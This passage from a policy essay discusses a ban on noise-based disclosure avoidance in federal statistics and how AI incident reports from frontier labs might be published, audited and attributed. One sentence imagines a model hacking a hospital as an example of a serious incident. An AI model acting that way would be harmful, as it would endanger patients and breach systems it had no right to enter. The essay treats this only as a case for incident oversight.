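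APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), by an association of public data users, expects disruption to business data too, specifically County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by county and industry. It also disputes the claim about accuracy, because rounding also introduces errors. For example, rounding a county's 14 factories to the nearest ten gives 10, while adding noise of up to 2 either way gives a number from 12 to 16.

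The Bureau's leaders replied at a statisticians' conference in Boston on August 2 (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). They said that the order discontinued no statistical products and that the legal standard of confidentiality had not changed. They also argued that readers can see and allow for rounding and blank cells more easily than noise. But Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, acknowledged that putting accuracy first while holding protection constant would have "unavoidable" consequences. He called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision".

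Hawes was right about the balance, but the order does more than set it. A policy official can reasonably decide that accuracy matters more than detail. Banning one technique for every product, whatever the law or the data require, also dictates how statisticians carry out that decision. The p-percent rule likewise involves both policy and technical decisions. How close an estimate may come to a lab's figure is a policy question, while finding the least damaging way to keep estimates outside that limit is a technical one.

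Banning noise would matter little for data on AI incidents, because noise works poorly with only five labs. The ban does not cover CAISI or the states. But if Congress asked the Census Bureau to survey the labs, the Bureau could not use noise, and a later secretary could change the allowed methods again just as quickly.

About a dozen of the states that supply unemployment insurance records for some of the Bureau's employment statistics were better prepared. Their data-sharing agreements require noise, so the Bureau will keep adding it to those statistics until the agreements change. A lab or state that shares incident data with a federal agency could also write protections into its agreement. The agreement should set a standard, such as a limit on how closely anyone can estimate one lab's figure, and require notice before the agency changes its method. Requiring a particular technique would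 be riskier, because one that is safe today may become easy to defeat.

### The case for naming the lab

Serious incidents may not need anonymity. If a model hacks a hospital, the hospital knows and its patients soon will, so a summary that refers to "a frontier developer" protects nobody. Customers who depend on the same model have a reason to know what happened. Keeping files secret can also hide an official's failure, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

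The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already publishes crash reports from companies that run automated driving systems, and it names the companies. Companies can ask it to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, and Tesla has kept its crash descriptions private this way. Readers can therefore see that a company had a crash but may not learn what its system did wrong. This is another reason for officials, rather than labs, to decide what to redact.

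There are two good arguments against naming the lab. First, describing the failure might help an attacker, but that only justifies waiting until the failure is fixed, as with a supervisor's findings. Second, labs will report less if their reports lead to headlines. This risk is real for near misses, which only the lab may know about. It is smaller for accidents that injured people or breached another company's systems, because the lab can't count on keeping them secret and faces a fine for trying.

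Publishing each lab's incident count is harder to defend than publishing accounts of individual incidents that name the lab. Lab A may have reported 7 incidents because it monitors its models closely, while Lab E may have reported 0 because it isn't looking for them. A public ranking would penalize the lab with better monitoring. The agency should instead publish a short factual account of each serious incident, written by its own staff so that the lab's original report stays confidential. It should publish near misses only as an anonymous total across all labs.

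Someone also needs to check whether labs that report no incidents actually had none. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires these auditors to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which includes the lab's procedures for identifying incidents, but not with the separate section that requires the lab to report them. An auditor who can already read the lab's internal logs could compare them with its incident reports at little extra cost, and the Illinois legislature could add that task before the first audits begin.
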